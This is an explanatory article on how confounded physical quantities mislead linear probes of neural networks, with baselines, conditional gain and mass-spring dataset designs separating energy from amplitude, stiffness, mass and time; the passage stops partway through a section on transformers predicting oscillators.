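# Confounded physical quantities in neural network probing, and datasets that separate them

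## How a probe for one physical quantity can read another

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries in its internal state. A researcher runs a trained network on some input, records the numbers inside it, and fits a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a chosen quantity from those numbers. If the probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the quantity. Much of the probing literature concerns language, where the quantity might be a word's part of speech. Researchers now also probe networks that predict springs, fluids, orbits and video, and look for energy, force or speed.

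Physical quantities usually vary together. A faster object has more kinetic energy, a wider swing has more energy and a higher top speed, and anything with friction loses energy over time. A probe for energy can therefore score well by reading speed, amplitude, or elapsed time. A confounder is a quantity that varies with the target, so that a probe reading it appears to read the target.

### Activations, probes and R²

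A neural network turns input into output through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies every number on the list by a weight and adds the results together with a constant. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives the standard form, which for a single target is

ŷ = wᵀa + b

where a is the list of activations, ŷ the prediction, and w and b the weights and constant that make the squared error smallest. The network itself stays frozen while the researcher fits w and b. Most probes are linear because a more flexible one might compute energy for itself out of other things it finds in the activations.

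The score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the target from its mean)

A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on data it wasn't fitted to.

A probe can score well while reading the wrong quantity. Suppose a network's input shows pucks sliding across a table, one of its activations equals the puck's speed v, and nothing in the network depends on the puck's mass m. Every puck weighs 1 kg, and the speeds are spread evenly between 1 and 2 metres per second. Kinetic energy, ½mv², is so close to linear in v over that range that a linear probe for energy reaches an R² of 0.993. Someone who saw only the score could wrongly conclude that the network represents energy.

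The researcher then tests the probe on pucks of 1 to 3 kg, with mass independent of speed. The probe predicts the same energy for heavy and light pucks moving at the same speed, and its R² falls to about −0.6. Refitting it on the new pucks raises R² to 0.59, but all of that comes from speed, because the network still does not represent mass. The score could be mistaken for a partial success at reading energy.

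### Definition, sampling and dynamics

The remaining correlation of 0.59 comes from the definition of energy, whose formula includes speed, so the two vary together even when the experimenter draws speed and mass independently. The earlier correlation of 0.993 was mostly due to sampling, meaning the experimenter's choice of which cases to include. Every puck had a mass of 1 kg, so only speed could change the energy. Sampling correlations are often harder to notice than this one. For example, if the large objects in a collection of videos happen to move slowly, size and speed are correlated in that collection even though no law of physics links them.

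A system's dynamics can also tie two quantities together. For example, friction drains energy, so energy falls over time. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (Zang, Hao and Cai, 2026) gives a less familiar example, using the standard simulated model of a nerve cell. Ion channels in the cell's membrane have gates, and each gate relaxes towards a position that depends on the membrane voltage. The m gate relaxes so fast that it is nearly always close to that position. In experiments where the researcher imposes the voltage, the voltage alone predicts the m gate with an R² of 0.976, without using any network activations.

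Whether new data can remove a correlation depends on the correlation's source. New data can completely remove a correlation that comes from sampling. It can also remove one that comes from a definition, if the formula contains other variables that can be changed. For example, heavy pucks can be paired with slow speeds until energy no longer follows speed. A correlation that comes from the dynamics is harder to remove. Varying the starting energy and the friction weakens the correlation between energy and time across trajectories, but energy still only decreases within each trajectory.

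No probe can separate two quantities when each determines the other. In a frictionless spring of fixed stiffness, each amplitude corresponds to exactly one energy, and vice versa. Activations that encode one therefore encode the other, and more trajectories of the same spring would not change this. A linear probe might still predict amplitude slightly better than energy, because energy is proportional to amplitude squared. That difference reflects how the network stores the number, and a slightly more flexible probe would erase it. To find out which of the two quantities the network holds, the researcher needs a different system, such as a second spring with another stiffness.

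### What the confounder predicts without the network

The simplest safeguard is the confounder-only baseline, which is the R² that a model reaches when it predicts the target from the confounder alone, without using the network. For the mixed pucks this baseline is 0.59, so a probe score of 0.95 is good evidence that the probe reads more than the confounder, but a score of 0.60 is almost none.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calls this kind of baseline a floor and computes it for several well-known probes of language models. One is a probe of Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. Earlier researchers had read the colour of each square from the network's activations. A floor that records who placed each disc and ignores every later change of colour gets 80 percent of squares right, while the linear probe for black,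 white or empty gets 74 percent. When the labels are "mine", "theirs" or empty, the linear probe reaches 99 percent against a floor of 81, so in that form the activations do contain information beyond who placed each disc.

If a baseline scores as high as a probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network represents the quantity. The high baseline doesn't show that the network lacks the quantity either, and Garg does not claim that it does. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations score between 0.94 and 0.98, and simple counts of words and letter sequences in the conversation score between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations came from language models playing users with those attributes, so the attributes were in the wording by design, and the data cannot show whether the network represents them.

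The baseline can also be wrong because the model used to fit it is too weak. If the target depends on the square of the confounder, for example, a straight-line model gives too low a baseline and makes the network look better than it is. Garg fitted linear models, small neural networks and boosted decision trees and selected among them, which raised the baseline for the black-and-white Othello labels from 0.76 to 0.80.

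### Conditional gain

Subtracting a confounder-only baseline from a probe's score can understate what the network encodes beyond the confounder. If a probe for energy has an R² of 0.95 and the baseline has 0.93, subtraction credits the network with only 0.02. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate the problem with a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Such cases are rare, so the representation scores below a baseline that sees just the word, and the difference is negative even though the representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

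Their remedy is to fit two probes, one on the baseline alone and one on the baseline and the activations side by side, and to take the difference. For a continuous target such as energy, Garg shows that this comes down to a difference in R²:

conditional gain = R²(confounder and activations) − R²(confounder alone)

Conditional probing normally uses log-loss. If the probe's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width, this loss becomes squared error plus a constant, and dividing by the target's variance gives R².

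In the example, the confounder leaves 0.07 of the variance unexplained. With enough data, the joint probe must score at least 0.95, because it includes the activations, and at most 1. Its gain over the confounder alone is therefore between 0.02 and 0.07, but the two headline scores don't determine its exact value. If the joint score is 0.95, the activations account for 29 percent of that unexplained variance. If it is 0.99, they account for 86 percent, and the plain probe scored only 0.95 because the network stores the confounder imprecisely.

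In their nerve-cell study, Zang and colleagues trained models on current and voltage only, then tried to read the m gate from the models' internal state, which had three, five or six dimensions.

| Dimensions | R² from voltage alone | R² from internal state alone | R² from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.650 | 0.992 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.922 | 0.994 |

In every row the internal state does worse than the voltage, so subtracting the voltage's score from its score would give a negative number. But adding the internal state to the voltage removes 67 to 77 percent of the error left by the voltage alone. Presumably this is because the gate lags briefly behind a changing voltage, and the internal state contains information about that lag that the voltage at that instant does not.

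The choice of baseline can also change a finding about where information sits. In RoBERTa, a language model with twelve layers above its word embeddings, subtracting baseline performance suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. When Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the word embeddings instead, they found that only the information already available from the word itself was fading, and that the information the embeddings lacked persisted into much deeper layers.

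A positive conditional gain rules out the explanation that the confounder, in the form given to the baseline, accounts for the probe's whole score. That form matters a great deal in physics. If the speeds of the 1 kg pucks run from 0 to 2 metres per second, a straight-line baseline on speed reaches 0.94. If the network holds the square of the speed, adding its activations raises the score to 1. This gain of 0.06 comes entirely from the curvature that the straight line misses, since the network holds no information beyond speed. The same effect could account for the whole gain in the 0.95 and 0.93 example, and giving the baseline the squared term or a flexible model would fix it. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of probe family to the researcher, which is reasonable for a general method, but a conditional gain has little meaning until one knows what the baseline was allowed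 to use. A second confounder missing from the baseline can also produce a gain.

The size of the conditional gain also depends on how much gain is available. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies into one estimate, and probed them for the studies' total precision, with the studies' reported sampling variances as the baseline. When the test data shifted, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the most that any linear model could gain from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network recovered 95 percent of the available gain both before and after the shift. A narrow spread of masses or heavy measurement noise in a physical dataset could shrink a conditional gain in the same way.

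### Shuffled labels

A probe may also have learned the task by itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can succeed on these labels only by memorising them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe got 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8. The second probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task means very little, since it also does well on random labels.

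The nearest equivalent for trajectories is to assign each one the energy of another and use that wrong value for all its frames. A probe that still scores well must be recognising individual trajectories, most likely because frames from the same trajectory appear in both the probe's training set and its test set.

This control does not rule out the confounder. Shuffling the energies also breaks their link with speed, so the control score collapses whether the real probe was reading energy or speed. A probe that reads only speed would therefore pass with high selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, but that claim is too strong for confounded quantities.

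The control has also drawn criticism in language research, the field it was designed for. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. It argues that the control is therefore an easier and less language-like task, and that the best model for it would simply memorise each word's label.

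Researchers can control for a known confounder by shuffling labels only among examples that share the same value of it. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat that control. The physical version would shuffle energies only among trajectories of equal or nearly equal amplitude, and any score above that control would have to come from something other than amplitude.

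### Several correlated features at once

In a real dataset, energy may correlate with amplitude, mass, speed and time at once, which makes it awkward to work through baselines one at a time. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the probe's usual direction. Their Encoding Probe uses regularised linear regression to reconstruct the activations from a list of known features. They then remove one feature, refit the regression, and record how much the unexplained variance (1 − R²) rises. The increase measures what that feature contributes beyond all the others on the list. The increases for different features are on the same scale because every feature is used to explain the same activations.

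Ordinary probe scores have no such scale, so a higher score for one feature does not mean that it matters more to the representation. In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe at its best layer identifies the speaker with 94.5 percent balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. Yet in the reversed analysis, removing the speech sounds or the acoustic features hurts the reconstruction more than removing the speaker does. Shen and colleagues also tested the old suspicion that probes for grammar only detect which word is present. In both the text model and the speech models, removing the grammatical features raised the unexplained variance even with word features still in the regression, so word identity cannot be the whole explanation.

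The method has weaknesses that would carry over to physics. When two features are nearly identical, removing either one barely changes the result because the other supplies the same information, so both seem unimportant. Their shared contribution shows up only when they are removed together, as Shen and colleagues also did with their feature groups. The method also attributes more to features with more dimensions. Reducing the word features from 100 dimensions to 25 cut their measured contribution to about 57 percent of the original. Like conditional gain, the method cannot detect a confounder that is missing from the list. Shen and colleagues state that the Encoding Probe "remains observational rather than interventional". It finds statistical associations and cannot establish what role a feature plays in the network's computation.

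A probe can decode a quantity that the network does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) decoded verb tense with roughly 80 percent accuracy from networks whose training task held tense constant, so that tense could not have helped. Showing that a network uses a quantity requires intervening on its activations. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a network from which energy can be decoded with an R² near 1, but changing the decoded value affects the next prediction no more than a random change does.

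## Mass on a spring: datasets that separate energy from amplitude, mass and time

A mass on a spring is one of the simplest systems in which energy has several confounders at once. A block of mass m slides without friction, and a spring of stiffness k pulls it back towards its resting point with a force of size kx, where x is the distance from that point. The block swings back and forth as

x(t) = A cos(ωt + φ), where ω = √(k/m)

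The amplitude A is the furthest the block gets from rest, ω sets how fast it swings, and φ fixes the point in the swing at which the clock starts. The velocity is v = −Aω sin(ωt + φ), so the energy of motion and the energy stored in the spring add up to

E = ½mv² + ½kx² = ½mω²A² sin²(ωt + φ) + ½kA² cos²(ωt + φ)

Since mω² = k, both terms have the same coefficient, and sin² + cos² = 1 leaves

E = ½kA² = ½mω²A²

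Time has cancelled out, so energy is a conserved quantity here and stays constant along a trajectory.

### How much of the energy one factor explains

With a single spring, k never changes, and energy and amplitude are one quantity. The obvious remedy is to simulate many springs, but this helps less than one might expect. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln E = ln k + 2 ln A − ln 2

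Suppose the experimenter draws ln k and ln A independently, each with variance s². The variance of ln E is then s² + 4s² = 5s², and amplitude contributes 4s² of it. A confounder-only baseline that uses only amplitude therefore reaches an R² of 4/5 for ln E, even though amplitude and stiffness are independent. Stiffness alone reaches 1/5. Doubling the standard deviation of ln k brings both to 1/2, so amplitude is still a strong confounder.

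Whether mass is a confounder depends on which parameters the simulation draws. If it draws the spring constant k, amplitude A and mass m independently, mass has no effect on the energy E = ½kA², because a heavier block on the same spring only oscillates more slowly. If it draws m, A and the angular frequency ω independently with equal spreads on the log scale, mass explains 1/9 of the variance of ln E, and frequency and amplitude explain 4/9 each.

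Quantities derived from the sampled parameters can also be confounders. The block's peak speed is ωA, and when k, A and m are sampled independently with equal log spreads, peak speed explains 5/6 of the variance of ln E, more than amplitude does. A researcher who checks only the simulation's own parameters would therefore miss a confounder stronger than any of them.

### Why one dataset is not enough

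An experimenter might hope for a cleverer way of choosing springs, so that energy correlates with neither stiffness nor amplitude. No such dataset exists unless every trajectory has the same energy. Taking the covariance of ln E with each side of the sum above gives

Cov(ln E, ln k) + 2 Cov(ln E, ln A) = Var(ln E)

If ln E has zero covariance with both ln k and ln A, its variance is also zero, and the probe has nothing to predict. Lowering one covariance at a fixed variance raises the other. Using the raw quantities instead doesn't avoid this, because if E were independent of k and of A, ln E would still have zero covariance with ln k and ln A.

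Conditional gain does not solve this problem either. Stiffness and amplitude together determine the energy, so a flexible baseline that includes both already scores 1, and adding the activations cannot improve it. The baseline has to leave out at least one factor, and the researcher has to account for that factor in a different dataset.

To remove the correlation between energy E and amplitude A, the experimenter draws them independently and solves for the stiffness, k = 2E/A². To remove the correlation between energy and stiffness, the experimenter draws E and k independently and solves for A. Each method creates a new correlation, because the solved quantity is calculated from the two drawn ones. The table gives the R² between the quantities' logarithms when the two drawn quantities have equal spread on a log scale.

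| Drawn independently | Energy from amplitude | Energy from stiffness | Amplitude from stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| k and A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| E and A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| E and k | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the E and A dataset, stiff springs nearly always have small amplitudes. A probe for energy can no longer succeed by reading amplitude, but a probe for amplitude could now succeed by reading stiffness. The dataset is also hard to simulate, because if energies span a factor of 16 and amplitudes a factor of 4, the stiffness has to span a factor of 256. Discarding the springs with extreme stiffness brings back the original correlation between energy and amplitude, since the remaining springs all have energies roughly proportional to A².

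Fitting a separate probe on each dataset is less informative than it seems, because one probe can read stiffness and the other amplitude. It is better to fit one probe on the pooled data and score it on each dataset separately. If it scores well on both, neither amplitude alone nor stiffness alone can explain the result.

### Equal-energy sets

A small design with two stiffnesses and two amplitudes shows how such a test works. The energies are:

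| | A = 1 | A = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| k = 4 | 2 | 8 |

The soft spring with the wide swing and the stiff spring with the narrow swing form an equal-energy set. Both have an energy of 2, so an energy probe should predict the same value for both. If the dataset has equal numbers of soft and stiff springs at each amplitude, the best predictions from amplitude alone are 1.25 for narrow swings and 5 for wide ones. A probe that uses only amplitude would therefore predict four times as much energy for the soft spring as for the stiff one. A probe that uses only stiffness would predict more energy for the stiff spring.

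A researcher needs to test a probe on the corner springs as well as the equal-energy set, because a probe can pass the equal-energy test without computing energy. A probe that always outputs the same number passes, and so does one that adds a term for stiffness to a term for amplitude. Fitted to all four springs, the best such sum predicts 3.1 for both members of the equal-energy set and has an overall R² of 0.85. The corner springs reveal its errors, since it predicts 6.9 for the most energetic spring and a negative energy for the least energetic.

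Raw energy E is a safer probe target than ln E because no sum of a stiffness term and an amplitude term can reproduce it. If a network stores ln k and ln A in separate directions and never combines them, a linear probe can still read ln E perfectly by adding them, so a perfect linear score for ln E is weak evidence that the network has computed an energy.

### What the input can reveal about mass

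If both blocks in the equal-energy set have a mass of 1, they also have the same peak speed, 2, because energy is half the mass times the squared peak speed. At any fixed mass, energy determines peak speed, whatever the values of k and A. Adding a third block with a mass of 4, k = 4 and A = 1 separates the two quantities, because its energy is still 2 but its peak speed is 1.

Varying the mass creates a different problem, because the network may have no way to find out what the mass is. A record of positions and velocities gives the amplitude and the frequency, and so it gives

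E/m = ½ω²A²

which is half the squared peak speed. It does not give E. A block of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1 moves exactly like a block of mass 4 on a spring of stiffness 4, if both start in the same way, yet the second has four times the energy. If ln m is independent of ln(E/m) and has the same spread, no probe of a network that sees only the motion can exceed an R² of 0.5 for ln E. A score of 0.5 might look like a half-learned energy when in fact the network holds E/m perfectly.

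The same ambiguity arises when networks learn a formula for the dynamics. *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (Caglar, Kalabalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on the motion of particles around a black hole. The network learned a Lagrangian, a function of position and velocity from which the equations of motion follow. It predicted orbits well, but the learned function contained terms that the textbook Lagrangian lacks, including one that depended on position even at zero velocity. This is possible because different Lagrangians can produce the same motion. Caglar and colleagues point out that even if the function had the standard form, quadratic in the velocities, the motion would determine it only up to a constant factor. For the spring, that factor scales m, k and the energy equally.

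The simplest fix is to supply the mass as an input. Alternatively, the dataset can include an interaction from which the mass can be inferred. In a brief collision with a body of known mass M, conservation of momentum gives m = M|ΔV/Δv|, where ΔV is the change in the known body's velocity and Δv the change in the block's. Attaching a known extra mass to the block also works, because the drop in frequency depends on the block's original mass. If the dataset includes none of these, E/m is the right target for the probe.

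### Friction and elapsed time

Light friction makes the amplitude shrink as e^(−γt), where γ is the damping rate. Energy depends on the square of the amplitude, so apart from a small ripple within each swing

ln E ≈ ln E₀ − 2γt

where E₀ is the starting energy. Take γ = 0.1 and frames spread evenly over times from 0 to 10. The term 2γt then runs evenly from 0 to 2. A quantity spread evenly over a span w has a variance of w²/12, so time contributes 4/12. If ln E₀ spans 1 unit, it contributes 1/12, and time alone explains 80 percent of the variance of ln E. If ln E₀ spans 4 units, it contributes 16/12, and time's share falls to 20 percent.

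When ln E₀ spans 4 units, the most energetic trajectory starts with about 55 times the energy of the least energetic. Reducing time's share to 5 percent would require a ratio of about 6,000. Varying the friction also reduces time's share, and it requires a much smaller range of starting energies. If γ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.2, time explains 39 percent even when ln E₀ spans only 1 unit.

The experimenter can also remove the correlation between energy and time completely, using the same method as for amplitude. For each trajectory, they draw a time t and an energy E independently, solve for the starting energy that produces E at time t, and keep only the frame at t. Late frames then come from trajectories that started with a lot of energy, so starting energy and time are now correlated.

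This confounder matters especially in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer handles all the frames in parallel, so its designers add a position code to each input, a list of numbers that marks the frame's place in the sequence. If the frames are evenly spaced, the position code supplies the time, and a probe can read it before the network has learned any physics. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, write the activation at the bottom of a transformer as an embedding of the input plus the position code. At that layer, subtracting the average activation at each position therefore removes the code exactly. Higher layers can mix position with content, so subtraction may leave some of the position code behind there.

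Comparing only frames from the same time step gives much the same protection. But if γ is the same for every trajectory, the differences in ln E at a given time step equal the differences in ln E₀. A probe that reads starting energy would then pass, so γ has to vary across trajectories as well.

### Three kinds of held-out sweep

A held-out sweep excludes some parameter values from the fit and uses them for testing. How to interpret a failure depends on which values the experimenter leaves out.

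One option is to fit the probe on amplitudes from 1 to 3, leaving out those between 1.8 and 2.2, and then test it both inside and outside the gap. If the probe does well on both sides of the gap but badly inside it, it has probably memorised individual springs, or the network's activations change erratically from one spring to the next. Passing this test is only weak evidence that the probe reads energy rather than amplitude. Amplitude varies smoothly through the gap, so a probe that reads amplitude will usually pass too.

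Holding out a combination of values is a much better test for confounders. In the four-spring design, the researcher can fit the probe on three springs and hold out the one with k = 4 and A = 2, so that both values appear in the fitted data but never together. A probe that adds a stiffness term to an amplitude term fits the first three springs exactly. It starts from 0.5, adds 1.5 for the stiffer spring and 1.5 for the wider swing, and predicts 3.5 for the held-out spring, whose energy is 8. If a probe fails on an unseen combination, it usually either relied on a relation between the factors that held only in the fitted data or did not read out their product.

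The third kind of sweep tests values beyond the fitted range. Suppose the stiffness is fixed at 1 and a network stores the amplitude. A linear probe for energy fitted on amplitudes from 1 to 2 does as well as the one for the 1 kg pucks did, because energy is nearly linear in amplitude over that narrow range. But at an amplitude of 3 the probe predicts 3.4 when the energy is 4.5, and at 4 it predicts 4.9 when the energy is 8.

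A probe's failure beyond the range is hard to interpret when the network was never trained there. The network's activations may stop growing, or its predictions may go wrong, and then even a good probe would fail, so it makes sense to check the network's predictions first. If they are still accurate and the probe is not, the probe does not track energy in general, either because it tracks another quantity or because the network represents energy nonlinearly.

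Caglar and colleagues trained the black-hole network at distances from 50 to 300, in units where the black hole's radius is 2. On the same scale, Mercury orbits the Sun at about 40 million, far outside the training range, and they leave open whether what the network learned would apply there. Its predictions of how fast time passes for the particle were already drifting in the outer part of the training range.

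### Splitting by trajectory

Suppose a researcher simulates 100 frictionless springs and records 200 frames of each. The probe set has 20,000 frames but only 100 energies, because energy is constant along a trajectory. If the researcher randomly assigns frames to fitting and testing, the fitting data will contain similar frames from the same trajectory, with the same energy label, for nearly every test frame. The probe can then score well by matching each test frame to its trajectory and outputting the energy it learned for that trajectory.

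A linear probe on a layer with hundreds of activations can memorise a small dataset. Cagnetta and Acevedo make a similar point about the transformer they trained, whose layers have 768 activations. Only 32 inputs are possible at the first position in a sequence, and only 256 by the second, so even a layer with random weights makes every function of the input linearly readable there. A hundred trajectories are harder to memorise than a hundred single points because the frames within each trajectory differ. A probe could still memorise them, so an untrained copy of the network is a useful control.

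The researcher should keep all frames from a trajectory on the same side of the split. Trajectories that differ only in their starting point φ should also stay together, because with the same k, m and A they trace the same motion with a delay. Error bars should be based on a sample size of 100 trajectories, not 20,000 frames. Friction makes the energy change from frame to frame, but the starting energy and damping rate still identify the trajectory, so its frames should still stay together.

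### Training set and probe set

A researcher can apply these designs to the network's training set or to the probe set, which is the data used to fit and test the probe. Decorrelating the probe set lets the researcher test what a frozen network represents, including a network that somebody else trained. Decorrelating the training set changes the network, but a probe fitted on frames from a single spring will still read amplitude. Where new simulations are impossible, reweighting the existing data can sometimes decorrelate the quantities, as in the particle-detector case below.

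Experiments on images show what correlated training data do to a network. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers, called latents, and rebuild the image from them. Researchers often want each latent to follow one factor, such as an object's size. Träuble and colleagues took image collections in which all factors varied independently and drew training images so that two of the factors, c₁ and c₂, rose together:

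p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

The constant α puts the two factors on the same scale, and a smaller σ makes the correlation stronger. They trained 180 models for each setting, using six training methods, and scored how hard it was to separate the two factors in the latents. For object size and viewing angle in a set of computer-drawn scenes, this entanglement score rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation. The score rose much less in their other two main tests, from 0.11 to 0.17 for the orientation and horizontal position of flat shapes, and from 0.16 to 0.20 for two joints of a robot arm.

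In the strongly correlated scenes, one latent typically encoded the shared increase in size and angle, and another encoded small deviations from that trend. A network trained on springs whose stiffness and amplitude rose together might likewise represent both along one direction. Energy would be easy to decode from that direction, even though training had not required the network to distinguish stiffness from amplitude.

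These autoencoders mix the factors because they assume that their latents are independent. If each latent followed one factor, the model would generate every combination of size and angle, including those missing from the training data, and would fit the data worse. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a model can match correlated data perfectly only if its latents mix the factors. Because the proof depends on independent latents, it doesn't automatically apply to a network trained to predict a block's next position.

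The information survived the mixing, however. Träuble and colleagues took one of the strongly correlated models and showed it large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with zero probability in training. The model reconstructed the images correctly. In its internal representation, the training images formed a slanted grid of sizes and angles, and the new images fell where an extension of that grid would put them. They examined only one model this way, the one with the best separation score in its group of 180, so the result shows that such generalisation can happen but not how often it does.

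They also fitted a linear regression, in effect a linear probe, from the two mixed latents to the two true factors. With 100 labelled images, the average entanglement score over the 180 models fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 it fell only to 0.15, compared with 0.07 for the uncorrelated pairs. This is encouraging for anyone who has to probe an existing network, because most of the entanglement was linear and could be removed with few labels. The regression failed in some settings, for example when a factor, such as colour, had no natural order.

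Another of their remedies, applied during training, was to give the autoencoder pairs of images that differed in just one factor, without labelling which one. Many models then separated the factors perfectly, even though the factors were still correlated across the dataset. For springs, this would mean using pairs of trajectories that share every parameter but one.

Correlated data can also mislead a probe when the network represents the quantities separately. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with an exact solution. Two quantities have a correlation of 0.8, and the model receives a noisy measurement of each. The best linear estimate of either quantity puts a weight of 0.81 on its own measurement and 0.14 on the other's, because the correlated measurement helps average out the noise. This estimate explains 91.9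 percent of the variance, but the same weights explain only 87.6 percent when the correlation drops to zero.

A linear probe is this kind of regression. If a network encodes energy with some noise and also encodes amplitude, a probe fitted on correlated data will put some weight on amplitude. Its score will drop on a decorrelated test set even though the network encodes energy. The size of the drop helps to distinguish this case from one where the probe can read only amplitude. A probe that read only amplitude, without noise, would have an R² of 0.64 on the correlated data and −0.64 on the uncorrelated data, a far larger drop than 4.3 points.

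Funke and colleagues compared two ways of training a model to avoid the borrowing. Forcing the two internal codes to be independent cut the explained variance to 69.8 percent on the correlated data and 65.0 percent on the uncorrelated data, because accurate codes for correlated quantities cannot be independent. A conditional method, which required independence only among cases that share the same value of one quantity, explained 90.9 percent of the variance on both. They also tested photographs of faces, arranging the data so that smiling was common among men and rare among women. An ordinary model failed to recognise the rare unsmiling men in 49 percent of cases, and the conditional method reduced this to 25 percent.

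Their method for images shuffles parts of the internal code among examples with the same label, so it needs categorical labels, and energy and amplitude would have to be binned first. The researcher must also know in advance which correlation to remove. For probing, their test procedure may be more useful than their training method. They score each model on correlated, uncorrelated and oppositely correlated data. For springs, the oppositely correlated data would pair stiff springs with small amplitudes, and in the extreme case every example would have the same energy.

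Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how much correlated variables raise the R² of a linear probe in a small transformer trained on fully known data. The data are sequences of 32 symbols that a program builds from the top down, replacing each symbol with a pair according to fixed rules. Each pair therefore has a hidden parent, each pair of parents has its own parent, and so on. The rules make parents and children correlated, so a linear probe for a parent reaches an R² of 0.11 to 0.23 wherever the activations encode its children. An activation that encodes only one child would also give a positive score for the parent.

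Their solution is a regression that predicts the activation from the variables, like the Encoding Probe of Shen and colleagues. Each variable gets credit only for what the others cannot predict, so a parent that the activation does not encode gets exactly zero. The results come from one set of rules and one training run, but the zero follows from the mathematics of the regression and would hold elsewhere.

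This method works on the symbol sequences because no variable there is a sum of functions of the others. Springs are harder because log energy is exactly such a sum, so the regression cannot separate its effect from those of the other variables. For raw energy, such a sum leaves only 15 percent of the variance unexplained in the four-spring design, and the regression can estimate energy's effect only from that 15 percent.

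A drawback of changing the training set is that it can also change how well the network learns the dynamics. Caglar and colleagues compared five ways of drawing training states for their black-hole network, using 120,000 states each and the same architecture. Their baseline drew positions and velocities independently. Fast-moving states dominated, and only 27 percent of states belonged to bound orbits, in which the particle neither escapes nor falls into the black hole. Another sampler drew the energy directly and then divided it between radial and sideways motion, which made every state bound. The other three drew velocities and rejected states with too much energy or too little angular momentum. The most elaborate of these mixed a narrow and a broad range of radial speeds to cover both near-circular and elongated orbits, and 92 percent of its states were bound.

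On each of eight test orbits, the network trained on the mixed set had the smallest average error in distance. The baseline network did worst, even though its training loss had fallen by the largest fraction. Caglar and colleagues suggest that its loss fell quickly because it averaged over many fast, unbound states, which did little to improve the network's predictions for the bound orbits in the test. Because the test favours bound orbits, a baseline trained on few of them was likely to do poorly. That does not explain the results for the energy sampler, whose states were all bound and which still did worse than the velocity samplers on highly elongated and distant orbits.

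The recipes for springs also draw energy directly, to break its correlation with amplitude or stiffness. Caglar and colleagues did not probe their network's activations, so their comparison does not show whether energy would be easier or harder to decode after such training. But it suggests that a network trained on decorrelated springs may predict ordinary springs less well. A researcher who wants to know what an existing network represents should decorrelate the probe set and leave the training set unchanged.

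## A transformer that predicts oscillators, and three methods with overlapping signatures

Probes can also help show how a network makes its predictions. Any method for predicting motion calculates certain quantities along the way, and if a network uses that method, those quantities should appear in its activations. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, call these quantities intermediates. They looked for the intermediates of three standard numerical methods in small transformers that predict the motion of a spring, and could decode them for all three. This is only weak evidence that the transformers use any particular one of the methods, because the intermediates are so closely related that a network using one method would also appear to use the others.

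Kantamneni and colleagues' main dataset contains 5,000 simulated series of frictionless motion, each 65 steps long. Every step gives the block's position and velocity, and the network predicts the next pair from all the pairs so far. The input does not include the spring's frequency or the time between steps, so the network must infer whatever it needs from the motion. They trained 25 transformers on this task, with one to five layers and 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 activations per step in each layer. The journal version, *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (2024), adds that the models were GPT-style and took the raw numbers as input.

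### Why the intermediates are confounded

For a frictionless spring, position x changes at rate v, the velocity, and v changes at rate −ω₀²x, where ω₀ is the angular frequency. A 2×2 matrix A, with rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², 0), represents both rules. The time between steps is Δt.

A linear multistep method predicts the next state from several past states and their rates of change, and its intermediate is AΔt. A Taylor expansion starts from the latest state only and adds correction terms that contain AΔt, (AΔt)², (AΔt)³ and so on, up to some chosen order. Kantamneni and colleagues probed for the third power, to distinguish this method from the multistep one. The matrix exponential method multiplies the latest state by a single matrix, e^(AΔt), which gives the next state exactly. That matrix is the sum of all the Taylor terms:

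e^(AΔt) = I + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …

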